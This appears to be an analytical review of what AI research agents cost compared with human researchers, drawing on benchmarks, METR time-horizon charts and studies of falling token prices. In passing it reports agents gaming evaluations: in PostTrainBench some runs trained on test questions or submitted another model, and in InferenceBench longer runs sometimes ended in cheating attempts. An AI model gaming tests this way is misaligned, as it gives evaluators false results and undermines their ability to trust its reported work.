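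Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' cost with this improvement. Llama 3.1 405B, which averaged 6.3, was a good compromise, in that no other agent they tested was both cheaper and better. This helps a buyer choose between agents but not between an agent and a researcher, because the top human entry has no cost attached. Estimating that cost would also be hard, because the winner was the best of a whole field of teams. Counting only the winner's hours would be like running an agent eight times and paying only for the best run.

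*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Agents had ten hours on one H100 processor to post-train a small model for a particular test, with no starter code or data. Four models and seven tests made 28 combinations. The best agent, Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models. The human comparison is the commercial versions that the models' developers had post-trained and released, which scored 51.1%. Under the same limits, Opus 4.8 has since reached 32.9%, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026).

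The released models cost far more than the agents' work. Rank and colleagues say that official post-training takes thousands of processor-hours. At $3 an hour, 3,000 hours would cost $9,000, before wages, while an agent used at most $30 of processor time on each combination of model and test. But the developers' spending produced a general assistant that can chat, write code and follow safety rules, whereas the agents trained a separate model for each test. On narrow targets, the agents' models sometimes scored higher than the released ones. One agent brought Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. A fairer human baseline would be an engineer with the same raw model, the same single test and the same ten hours.

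The benchmark includes one very cheap alternative to agents, which is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. This raised the raw models' score from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. The Sonnet 4.5 agent, with ten hours available, reached only 9.9%.

System cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models, come closer to estimating what the human work would cost. Some set thresholds on AI research tasks at the level a person would reach in 8 or 40 hours, which is $1,200 or $6,000 of labour at $150 an hour. An agent that passes the 40-hour threshold has done work that would cost at least $6,000 in human labour, plus whatever the person would have spent on experiments. Whether the agent saved money also depends on what it cost to run, including its failed attempts. The comparison also relies on an accurate estimate of human time. If an expert would need only 20 hours, the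 labour would cost $3,000.

### Adding the processors

Rank and colleagues report token and processor costs separately, which shows what a token-only comparison leaves out. Their token figures appear to cover all 28 combinations. Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in tokens. GPT-5.2 cost under $35 and scored 21.4%, close enough to Opus 4.6's score that the difference could be noise. On tokens alone, Opus 4.6 was at least 17 times as expensive. Processor time adds as much as $840 to each agent's cost. If both agents had used their full ten hours each time, Opus 4.6 would have cost less than twice as much as GPT-5.2 in total.

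Most agents stopped early, however. GPT-5.3 Codex at its high reasoning setting took an average of 1 hour 39 minutes. That would cut its processor bill to about $140 if the laboratory could let someone else use the machine for the remaining time. If the machine sat idle until the ten hours were up, the laboratory would still pay the full $840.

Cheating also adds to the cost. An AI judge looked for agents that had trained on test questions or submitted someone else's model, and the offending runs received the raw model's score. The judge raised 12 flags in 84 runs of Opus 4.6. If each flag was for a different run, a buyer would pay about a sixth more for each usable result.

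In *ResearchGym*, the processor probably costs more than the tokens. The benchmark takes five conference papers from 2025 and removes each paper's own method from the code. Agents must then beat the older methods that remain. The main agent, using GPT-5, had $10 for tokens and 12 hours on one A100 processor. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the processor would cost $24, more than twice the token allowance. If a run used both allowances in full, halving its tokens would cut the total cost by only about 15%.

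Counting processor time matters even more when one of the methods being compared uses no tokens. *InferenceBench* (2026) gives agents two hours on one H100 to make a language model answer requests as fast as possible. The best of 15 agents, using Sonnet 4.6, made it 8.08 times as fast as a simple baseline. SMAC, an ordinary program that searches for good settings, made it 11.53 times as fast in the same two hours. If only tokens were counted, SMAC would be free. If the H100 costs $3 an hour, each run costs $6 plus any tokens, so SMAC still gets the better result for less money.

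That changes if the cost includes labour, because someone had to tell the program which settings to vary. Half an hour of a researcher's time would cost $75. For a single server, an agent that used $20 of tokens would then be cheaper, though it would deliver a smaller speedup. Spread over a hundred servers, the set-up cost is 75 cents each, and the program is again the better choice. *InferenceBench* compares agents with software rather than with people, but an engineer given this job would presumably run a search program too.

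### The spread among models

Costs differ much more between models than scores do. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks, including training models, speeding up software and writing processor code. Each run had a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. The scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on how the agent's solution compares with the starting code and an expert's solution.

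| Model | Cost of one run | Average score | Best of three | Cost of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $89.9 | 0.739 | 0.790 | $270 |
| GPT-5.5 | $16.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | $50 |
| GLM-5.2 | $33.0 | 0.681 | 0.757 | $99 |

Li and colleagues list the cost of an average run next to the best score from three runs, which makes Opus 4.7 appear to reach 0.790 for $89.9 a task when that score took three runs, or about $270. Three runs of GPT-5.5 cost $50 and reached 0.772, which is better than an average run of Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 is the better choice for a buyer who can test the results and keep the best. That is easy on these tasks because they come with an automatic verifier. When picking the best run is hard, the average score matters more, and Opus 4.7 leads by 0.076 at more than five times the price.

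The cheapest model, LongCat-2.0, cost $3.9 a run. All seven models scored at least 0.668 on the best of three runs, so the best of three LongCat-2.0 runs, which cost about $12 in total, scored slightly higher than an average GPT-5.5 run, which cost $16.5.

These bills cover only inference. Li and colleagues also ignored the discount on text that a model rereads, so the real bills were probably much lower, though the discount may not have reduced every model's bill equally. Including the cost of processors would narrow the gap again. If six hours of processor time cost $18, Opus 4.7 would cost about three times as much as GPT-5.5.

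The expert solutions help set the scale, but the cost comparison leaves out the experts' time. A laboratory can therefore use the study to choose between agents, but not to decide whether to buy one at all. The table compares the study with the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Agent's budget | Costs counted | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 12 hours | About $466 a run | PhDs with four times the hours, best of three | People scored about twice as high |
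| MLRC-Bench | Eight trials, mostly of 5 hours | Model use | Top competition entry, score only | Best agent closed 9.3% of the gap |
| PostTrainBench | 10 hours on one H100 | Tokens and processors | Developers' released models, score only | 23.2% against 51.1% |
| *ResearchGym* | $10 and 12 hours on one A100 | Tokens | Published methods, score only | 1 of 15 runs beat the older methods |
| *InferenceBench* | 2 hours on one H100 | Equal processor time | None; automatic search instead | 8.08 times faster against 11.53 |
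| *Beyond Final Scores* | 2 to 12 hours, three runs | Tokens | Expert solutions, score only | 0.790 for the best model |

### What happens when the budget rises

Most of these results come from a single budget. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much scores depend on the budget. They tested models on software engineering, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cybersecurity, but not machine-learning research. In their main experiment, they ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, five times on every task under two conditions. The model could submit up to 999 answers in both conditions, but learned whether each answer was right in only one. When the record of a run grew too long, the model summarized it and continued.

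The limits ranged from 5 million tokens for exam questions to 30 million for software tasks, and reached 100 million in an earlier set of cybersecurity runs. The table shows how much the average score rose between the top of the usual range and the new limit. The last column converts this to the rise per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming the score grows steadily on a logarithmic scale of tokens.

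| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

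The small gain on TerminalBench came from raising the limit by only 37%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would raise scores almost as much as on FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat when it gains less than one point per tenfold increase, and by that standard all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they hit the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, models reach nearly their full score within the usual limit, and the next 14 million tokens add a third of a point.

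These curves show the most that a buyer could get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model had no way of knowing which one. When they scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. A laboratory without a good verifier would get the lower success rate for the same money.

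McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solve more tasks and solve them more reliably. They based this on each model's reach (the share of tasks it solved in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solved those tasks) and efficiency (how many tokens a solution took). Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, were more reliable on five and used fewer tokens on four.

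An earlier test by AISI and the company Irregular found a similar pattern in cybersecurity, where newer models kept improving at large budgets and older ones gained less. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the later work, reports this in terms of task length. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could do cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million, they could do tasks of about 14 hours.

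This fits another AISI finding, that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. On these figures, a one-hour task takes a person 60 times as long as a one-minute task but takes an agent about a thousand times the tokens, so the agent's cost advantage would shrink as tasks get longer. AISI also reports a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless it describes human time as a function of tokens. If it describes tokens as a function of human time, the agent's cost advantage would stay the same or grow as tasks get longer. The estimates use the cheapest successful run for each task, so they leave out the cost of failed runs.

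### Do small budgets understate agents?

joelbkr argues that many benchmark scores would be much higher if agents could use "adequate" labour. An agent has had enough, on this definition, when its score stops rising or, for readers who care about cost, when it has spent more than a person would. Evaluators usually stop well short of that because large runs are expensive. *PostTrainBench* is one of the post's main examples. Several agents stopped after two to four of their ten hours, although longer runs tended to score higher.

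That correlation could mislead, since better agents may simply work for longer. Rank and colleagues tested the effect of time directly by changing the limit. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours, but Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five. When they allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth, and the researchers abandoned that test. Raising the reasoning setting from medium to high also had mixed effects. GPT-5.3 Codex used 2.8 times the tokens, and its score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used nearly twice the tokens, but its score fell from 19.7% to 17.2%, perhaps by chance.

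*ResearchGym* provides stronger evidence against the argument. It resumed the best run on each task with another $10 and 12 hours, and the results did not improve. The first budget had not been tight either, as the agent had spent an average of only $4.31 on the main part of each task. The agent's main problem was carrying out a long experiment properly, rather than finding ideas. In separate runs, *ResearchGym* gave the agent the central idea of the published method, but in the two cases where the agent got that idea working on the main part of a task, its scores were still below those of the older methods.

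On *InferenceBench*, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with eight hours than with two. It achieved a speedup of 2.42 times in one hour, 3.37 in two and 3.24 in eight. Longer runs more often ended with a broken server or an attempt to cheat, both of which count as no speedup. Agents also used their time badly, and the median run tried only one set of non-default settings in two hours. With no extra time, Opus 4.7's speedup rose from 2.25 times to 8.61 when the prompt told it to change one thing at a time, record each result and keep the last 15 minutes for checks.

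A defender of joelbkr could blame these failures on the harness. A program that saved the best server would stop scores from falling, and restarting agents had helped on RE-Bench. McFadyen and colleagues tested restarts by dividing a fixed number of tokens among ten shorter runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved at least once rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with restarts than in one long run, perhaps because each short run ended too soon.

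The argument therefore holds where agents reach a limit while their scores are still rising, as on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but not where they waste much of their budget or leave it unspent, unless someone also improves the harness. Most of the plateaus, however, come from models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving, so current models might give different results in the same experiments.

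### What is missing without a human cost curve

The budgets in these benchmarks would buy very little human work. One attempt by Opus 4.6 at a single combination in *PostTrainBench* cost roughly $55, including the processor, which would pay a researcher for 22 minutes. A run of Opus 4.7 in *Beyond Final Scores* cost the same as 36 minutes of a researcher's time, and a full *ResearchGym* run cost the same as about 14 minutes. Few people could do more than read the instructions in that time. The agents would almost certainly beat humans given the same budgets, even though they lose to the finished human work that the benchmarks compare them with. The expenditure horizon is above the agent's budget, but these results can't show how far above.

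If an agent's score has levelled off, its horizon is the amount a person would spend to reach the same score. Rank and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to raise the raw models from 7.5% to around 30%, mostly by teaching them to follow instructions and format their answers correctly. If an engineer needed a day for each combination, each would cost about $1,230, including $30 of processor time, and that would be the horizon for an agent stuck at around 30%. But an engineer would probably write one training script and reuse it. If all 28 combinations together took one 40-hour week, each would cost about $245, and the horizon would be a fifth as large. The agent's $55 is cheaper in both cases.

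The cost of the finished human work would not settle this either. If a published method had taken three months, worth about $75,000 in wages, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the first $1,000. To find out, evaluators would have to give people the same tasks with several different budgets. Three experts working for 40 hours on each of the five *ResearchGym* tasks would cost $90,000 in wages, compared with the about $100,000 that Li and colleagues spent on inference alone.

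## Records of cost over time: longer tasks and cheaper tokens

METR has published one chart that does include a human cost curve. It plots the time horizons of several models, and of human software engineers, against the cost of an attempt. In December 2025, Ord used the chart in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace, and to assess whether that cost is rising.

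METR's better-known graph shows how quickly the best model's time horizon has grown, but not what each model cost to run. Ord estimates that over seven years models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate for a task grew about 100,000-fold. Researchers also made models far more efficient, so it isn't obvious how the cost of running them changed. If agents can do tasks three times as long each year and the cost of an attempt also triples, an agent still costs the same fraction of a human's wage for the task. If the cost grows faster than the time horizon, agents become less competitive with humans on cost as they become more capable. Ord compares this to Formula 1, which shows what cars can do but not what most people can afford to drive.

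### Hourly cost

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task as long as the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a human would take to do it. If an agent's horizon is two hours and attempting a task of that length costs $60, its hourly cost is $30, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

The chart is more useful for finding this figure than METR's total spending on each model, because it shows the horizon at each level of cost. The total would not give the figure because METR wants to know the best a model can do at any price, so it keeps the agent running until its performance stops improving, and sometimes long after that.

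If h(x) is the horizon an agent reaches by spending x on each attempt, its hourly cost is x / h(x). Ord calls the point where this cost is lowest the model's sweet spot. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and the sweet spot is where the curve touches the lowest-cost line it reaches. At that point, spending 1% more makes the horizon 1% longer. Diminishing returns begin before the sweet spot, although Ord describes it as the point where they set in. The horizon gained from each extra dollar peaks first and then falls, but the average horizon per dollar keeps rising until the two are equal.

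Ord also marks a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. Beyond that point, an agent needs at least 10% more money to handle tasks 1% longer. Ord admits that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary. The table gives the hourly costs that Ord read from the chart.

| Who does the work | Point on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |
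| Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

At its full horizon, o3 cost $525 an attempt, while an engineer would have charged $180. GPT-5's attempts cost about $10 on 45-minute tasks and $240 on two-hour tasks. Over the full two hours, GPT-5 averaged about $120 an hour, the same as the engineer, but the last 75 minutes of its horizon added $230, or $184 an hour.

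Models on the chart with longer horizons tend to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable increases in spending. If so, a forecast of when agents will first manage a week-long task would be too early for anyone who needs it done at a reasonable price. Ord expects practical use to lag further and further behind METR's trend.

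### How reliable are these rates?

Ord doubts the OpenAI figures. According to its page, METR was still estimating those costs using the price of the older o1 model, and Ord would not be surprised if the true costs were several times lower. At a third of the estimate, o3 would cost $117 an hour at its full horizon, slightly less than the engineer.

A token limit described by David Rein, a METR researcher, also suggests that the estimates are too high. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in late September 2025, he says METR was limiting agents to about 8 million tokens per task. If that limit applied to the runs on the chart, GPT-5's $240 attempt would have cost at least $30 per million tokens. OpenAI launched GPT-5 at $10 per million output tokens and $1.25 per million input tokens. At those prices, 8 million tokens would have cost only $80 even if all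 of them were output tokens, or $40 per hour for a two-hour task.

Rein thinks that METR's runs on longer tasks cost at most a tenth of what an expert would, although he says he doesn't know the exact figures. Kwa, West and colleagues similarly reported in METR's original paper on time horizons that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of the human cost. That figure leaves out failures, which Ord's hourly cost includes. But the gap between Rein's estimate and Ord's rates for OpenAI models is mainly a disagreement about data, and METR could settle it by publishing what the runs cost.

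The ends of some curves are also misleading because some models submitted their answers only when their budgets had nearly run out. Their curves look flat and then jump, but the models were probably making progress during the flat stretch, so it is hard to tell where saturation begins.

Ord's chart covers only a few models, and he did not calculate a correlation or fit a trend line. The chart plots hourly cost against horizon, not release date, so his conclusion that costs are rising over time depends on newer models having longer horizons. The two cheapest models don't fit the pattern of rising costs well. Grok 4 came out in 2025, about a year after Sonnet 3.5, and can handle much longer tasks, but both cost 40 cents an hour at their sweet spots.

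Ord found the same relationship between horizon and cost in a later METR chart that includes more models and counts tokens instead of dollars. The gap between OpenAI's models and the others is smaller in that chart, which again suggests that the dollar estimates were too high. On small token budgets, o1 did better than the newer o3 and GPT-5, so a buyer with simple tasks could have paid more for worse results by switching to a newer model.

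The harness also adds to the cost. Rein says that in many versions of METR's harness, the model proposes several actions, reviews them and picks the best. A simpler harness might be cheaper on easy tasks, so some of the hourly cost reflects METR's choices rather than the model.

### Cheaper than a person, or not at all

In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) describes a different pattern. He claims that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. If so, extra spending on agents eventually stops producing results, while extra spending on people continues to produce them.

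On this view, o3 at $350 an hour should be a rare case. But Cunningham describes individual tasks, while Ord's figure averages over tasks the agent solves and tasks it fails. Suppose an agent attempts ten two-hour tasks that an engineer would do for $240 each. It solves five for $10 each and spends $200 on each of the others without success. Every task fits Cunningham's description, because the agent either solved it for a fraction of the human price or didn't solve it. But the whole batch cost $1,050, or $210 for each task solved, only slightly less than the engineer's $240.

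This disagreement is therefore mostly about definitions. Cunningham's account helps a buyer who knows which tasks the agent can do, and Ord's helps one who has to find out by trying. The second buyer can also cap the spending on each task. If the agent had stopped at $20 per task, it would have solved the same five tasks for a total of $150.

Cunningham thinks a related claim is easier to test. He writes that agents have a lower elasticity than humans at every level of spending, meaning that a 1% increase in spending produces a smaller percentage gain. METR's chart supports this only for larger budgets. The human curve is nearly straight, so spending 1% more on an engineer's time lengthens the task they can do by about 1%. An agent gains more than that until it reaches its sweet spot, after which its returns fall quickly. Between 45-minute and two-hour tasks, each 10% increase in spending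 lengthened GPT-5's horizon by only about 3%.

This comparison assumes that doubling a task's length doubles its value. If a complete experiment is worth far more than two halves of one, the returns to both agents and humans would look higher, and the point where agents fall behind humans could move.

### How fast does a fixed result get cheaper?

Ord looked at the cost of the best models when they were new. The research organisation Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, which estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. If the first AI to complete some task costs $50,000 to run, a tenfold yearly fall would cut that to $5,000 after a year and $500 after two.

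Epoch AI gives several reasons for this. Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, a method called distillation. They can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Better software reduces the computation needed for each token, and new chips do that computation more cheaply.

Its main example comes from the FrontierMath benchmark. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27%, and in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over the eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

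Epoch AI and Ord agree on why new capabilities tend to be expensive. Much of the improvement in recent models comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. This training lets the model make good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every run. Ord also expects the price of any given task to fall eventually. The two analyses are compatible because Epoch AI tracks the price of one capability over time, while Ord compares each new frontier model with a person. They differ mainly on how long buyers will have to wait for lower prices.

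Prices may not keep falling this fast. Epoch AI thinks that models below some minimum size may never become capable agents, however well developers distil them. Distilled models also seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of a benchmark score could fall faster than the price of useful research.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the trend more systematically in *The Price of Progress*. They combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens that models had used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME (mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified (software bugs). For each benchmark, they estimated how the price of a run at a given score changed over time.

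The table gives their results for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The last row is the most relevant to research agents and also the least certain. It comes from only 13 data points, and the interval runs from prices rising by almost half each year to prices falling 32-fold each year. A laboratory that assumes its coding agents will get five or ten times cheaper each year is relying mostly on evidence from exam questions.

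The average also combines very different rates for different levels of capability. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. This suggests that prices fall fastest for capabilities that have only recently become possible, so an expensive new agent may become affordable quickly.

When prices fall because providers accept smaller margins, a laboratory that runs its own models doesn't benefit. Gundlach and colleagues tried to exclude this effect by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can run and which should therefore sell close to cost. On GPQA-Diamond and AIME, prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 1.4, leaving a factor of about 3 for better algorithms.

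### Why frontier bills still rise

Over the same period, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The best models are larger and reason for longer, which outweighs the fall in token prices. If tokens get ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best result still costs ten times as much.

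This is consistent with Ord's view that the frontier is getting more expensive, but it doesn't show that hourly costs are rising. In late September 2025, Rein thought the time horizon had been doubling every four months since 2024, which is eightfold a year. At that rate, the hourly cost rises only if the cost of an attempt rises more than eightfold a year. The range that Gundlach and colleagues found includes eight, so hourly costs could have risen or fallen. Their tasks also stay the same length from year to year, so the costs of agents taking on longer tasks may have risen faster.

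Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much this extra spending sped up progress. Compared with progress at a constant price, the best models' scores improved 48% faster on GPQA-Diamond, 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME. If METR's software tasks resemble SWE-bench more than GPQA's science questions, higher spending may explain only a small part of the trend in time horizons. But the SWE-bench estimate is based on only five frontier models.

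### What happens to prices across the market

Epoch AI's earlier work tracked the price per token. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equivalent performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying study found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI calls these data less than ideal evidence because they don't account for how many tokens reasoning models use.

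*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline by looking at the whole market instead of the cheapest way to reach a particular score. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and used benchmark scores to put models on a single capability scale. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of a given level of capability fell about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). Other reasonable treatments of the data give central estimates from 29% to 59%.

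Zhu tracked the same models from month to month and found that their prices fell by only 7% a year. Almost all the savings came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, such as DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 and GPT-5 nano that September. A laboratory that stays with one model to avoid retesting its harness will therefore save very little.

Part of the gap between 40% a year and tenfold a year comes from what each study measures. In Zhu's index, an improvement is worth the extra amount providers charge for stronger models over weaker ones, which is often modest. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues track what buyers would pay if they switched to the cheapest model that can reach a given score. But when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels of capability, prices fell by only 37% and 57% a year. Zhu notes that the studies cover different periods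 and levels of performance, so definitions may not explain all of the gap.

The estimated decline also depends on which months are included. In Zhu's main estimate, the entire decline happened in 2025 and the index rose slightly between January and July 2026, although the margin of error for that period includes a fall. Starting the calculation one month later, in February 2025, reduces the yearly decline from 40% to 35%.

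Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. The three methods cover different periods, and their results differ even in the direction of change.

| Period | Estimated yearly change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | 36% rise | 46% fall to 326% rise |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | 120% rise | 15% fall to 475% rise |
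| March to July 2026 | 38% fall | 77% fall to 86% rise |

An earlier version of the paper reported a result for completed tasks, but Zhu has withdrawn that result because the data don't support it. The token counts come from one set of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months.

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Zhu says that Emberson and Roodman, whose study produced this figure, looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. All three of Zhu's intervals exclude a fall that fast. But Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest in Epoch AI's study, so they can't show that Epoch AI is wrong.

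### How long until an agent is affordable?

If a task costs c times as much with an agent as with a human, and the agent's price falls by a factor of f each year, the wait until they cost the same is:

months to parity = 12 · ln(c) / ln(f)

For o3 at its full horizon, c is 350 / 120, or about 2.9. The wait is 8 months if prices fall fivefold a year and 5.6 months if they fall tenfold. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so at the slower rate an agent could have done the same work for an engineer's wage by the end of that year, around the time Ord published his analysis.

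This calculation compares the cost of an attempt with the cost of a finished job, but o3 fails half of tasks at its horizon. If failures are independent and easy to detect, a success costs $700 an hour. The table shows how much this lengthens the wait.

| Yearly fall in price | Wait from $350 an hour | Wait from $700 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 months | 41 months |
| Fivefold | 8 months | 13 months |
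| Tenfold | 5.6 months | 9 months |
| Thirteenfold | 5 months | 8 months |

The first row uses Zhu's price per token and assumes the number of tokens per task stays the same. It is probably too pessimistic for a buyer willing to switch to whichever model does the task most cheaply, but reasonable for one who replaces models slowly.

Research tasks can take longer to reach parity because token prices affect only part of an agent's cost. Suppose an agent uses $60 more processor time than a human would for each hour of human work it replaces. Its token cost would have to fall from $350 to $60, which would take 13 months instead of 8 if token prices fell fivefold a year. If the extra processor time cost more than $120, no fall in token prices would be enough. Processor prices fall much more slowly, by about 30% a year for the same performance, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues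 use.

The wait could also grow with each generation of models, as Ord expects. Suppose the best agents already cost more than humans on their longest tasks, and the hourly cost of the newest agents on such tasks doubles every year. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, each year's new tasks would take about four to five months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. If the length of the longest possible task doubles every four months, the length of the longest affordable task would double every five to six months. Practical use would then fall further behind what is possible, as Ord says, although no particular task would stay expensive for long, as Epoch AI says.

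A shortage of processors could interrupt the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that demand from agents, which have to process long records of their own work, may soon exceed supply. The price of using the best models would then rise while small models kept improving. A laboratory would wait longer to afford frontier agents, but it could probably use cheaper models for routine work sooner.

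### Evidence from newer models

Ord's dollar figures all come from models released by 2025, and more recent results suggest that agents have since become much cheaper on tasks of the same length. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, the number of tokens per human hour rose from 1.25 million on two-hour tasks to 3.6 million on 14-hour tasks.

Even so, the agent probably cost far less than a person would have. An engineer at $120 an hour would charge $1,680 for 14 hours, and the agent's 50 million tokens would match that only at an average of about $34 per million. In the coding runs that Smékal recorded, discounts on reread text brought the average token's cost down to about a twentieth of an output token's. At that ratio, a provider would have to charge more than $600 per million output tokens for the agent to cost as much as the engineer.

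Opus 5.5 was even cheaper on the research problems in *TasteVal*, where it usually beat the experts and cost about $4 for each hour they had worked. These problems were probably well within its abilities, whereas Ord's highest rates come from models working at the limit of their abilities.

In METR's NanoGPT experiment, Opus 4.8 had $6,700 of its allowance left when it reached its expenditure horizon. If it spent all of that, it gained at most another 0.2% speedup, at a cost of more than $33,000 for each 1%, compared with $2,500 for a person. Contrary to the strict version of Cunningham's claim, Opus 4.8 could still make progress beyond the horizon, but few laboratories would pay that much for it.

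## Reports of single research campaigns

Many of the best-known claims about research agents come from reports of a single campaign, in which agents made dozens or hundreds of attempts at one problem. These problems are often more valuable than those in benchmarks. But benchmark evaluators choose the tasks and budgets before they see any results, while developers usually decide what to publish about a campaign after they know how it went. Readers also often have to estimate what a success cost.

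### Autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes and measures the result. The program keeps changes that help and reverses the rest. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran for two days, tried 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model and cut its training time by 11% (from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*).

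The test on a larger model was a useful check against lucky measurements. Cunningham and Shetty note that the agent's improvements included changes of random seed, which would normally help only by luck. At least some of the 20 changes must have been real improvements, but the test combined them, so it doesn't show which ones.

The processor time was probably cheap. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* describes about 12 experiments an hour on one processor, so 700 experiments would take about 58 hours and cost about $175 at $3 an hour. Garry's List instead describes a run on eight H100s that tried 276 experiments and kept 29 changes. Two days on eight H100s would cost about $1,150 at the same hourly rate, and token charges would add to either figure.

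The human comparison is Karpathy's own earlier work on the code, in which he had not found these changes. That work has no stated cost, but METR's NanoGPT figures allow a rough estimate. An 11% cut equals almost 12 successive cuts of 1%, which would cost $2,300 at the rate for the early speedrun records and $29,000 at the later rate. The lower rate is probably closer, since the code had not been through years of competition. At that rate, an agent using eight processors would be cheaper than a person only if its tokens cost less than about $1,150, or $1.60 for each of 700 experiments.

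Karpathy also steered a second round, which cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. In a comment on Hacker News, he wrote that he had told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent returned changes to the model's architecture as well as the usual tuning. A person could have borrowed the same ideas for free, so the fair comparison is with someone adapting known techniques, who would charge about $1,700 at the early speedrun rate. A reader who saw only the final time might think the agent had invented the new architecture.

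### Kernels, schedules and training code

Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and an evolutionary search to choose among them. Cunningham and Shetty report that it achieved a 23% speedup of a kernel (a low-level processor program) used in training Gemini, and that it found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. They also cite TTT-Discover (2026), a method that keeps training a model while it works on a problem. It improved by more than 15% on the best human versions of a kernel for AlphaFold, a protein-structure program. The engineers who set the problem thought it used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better.

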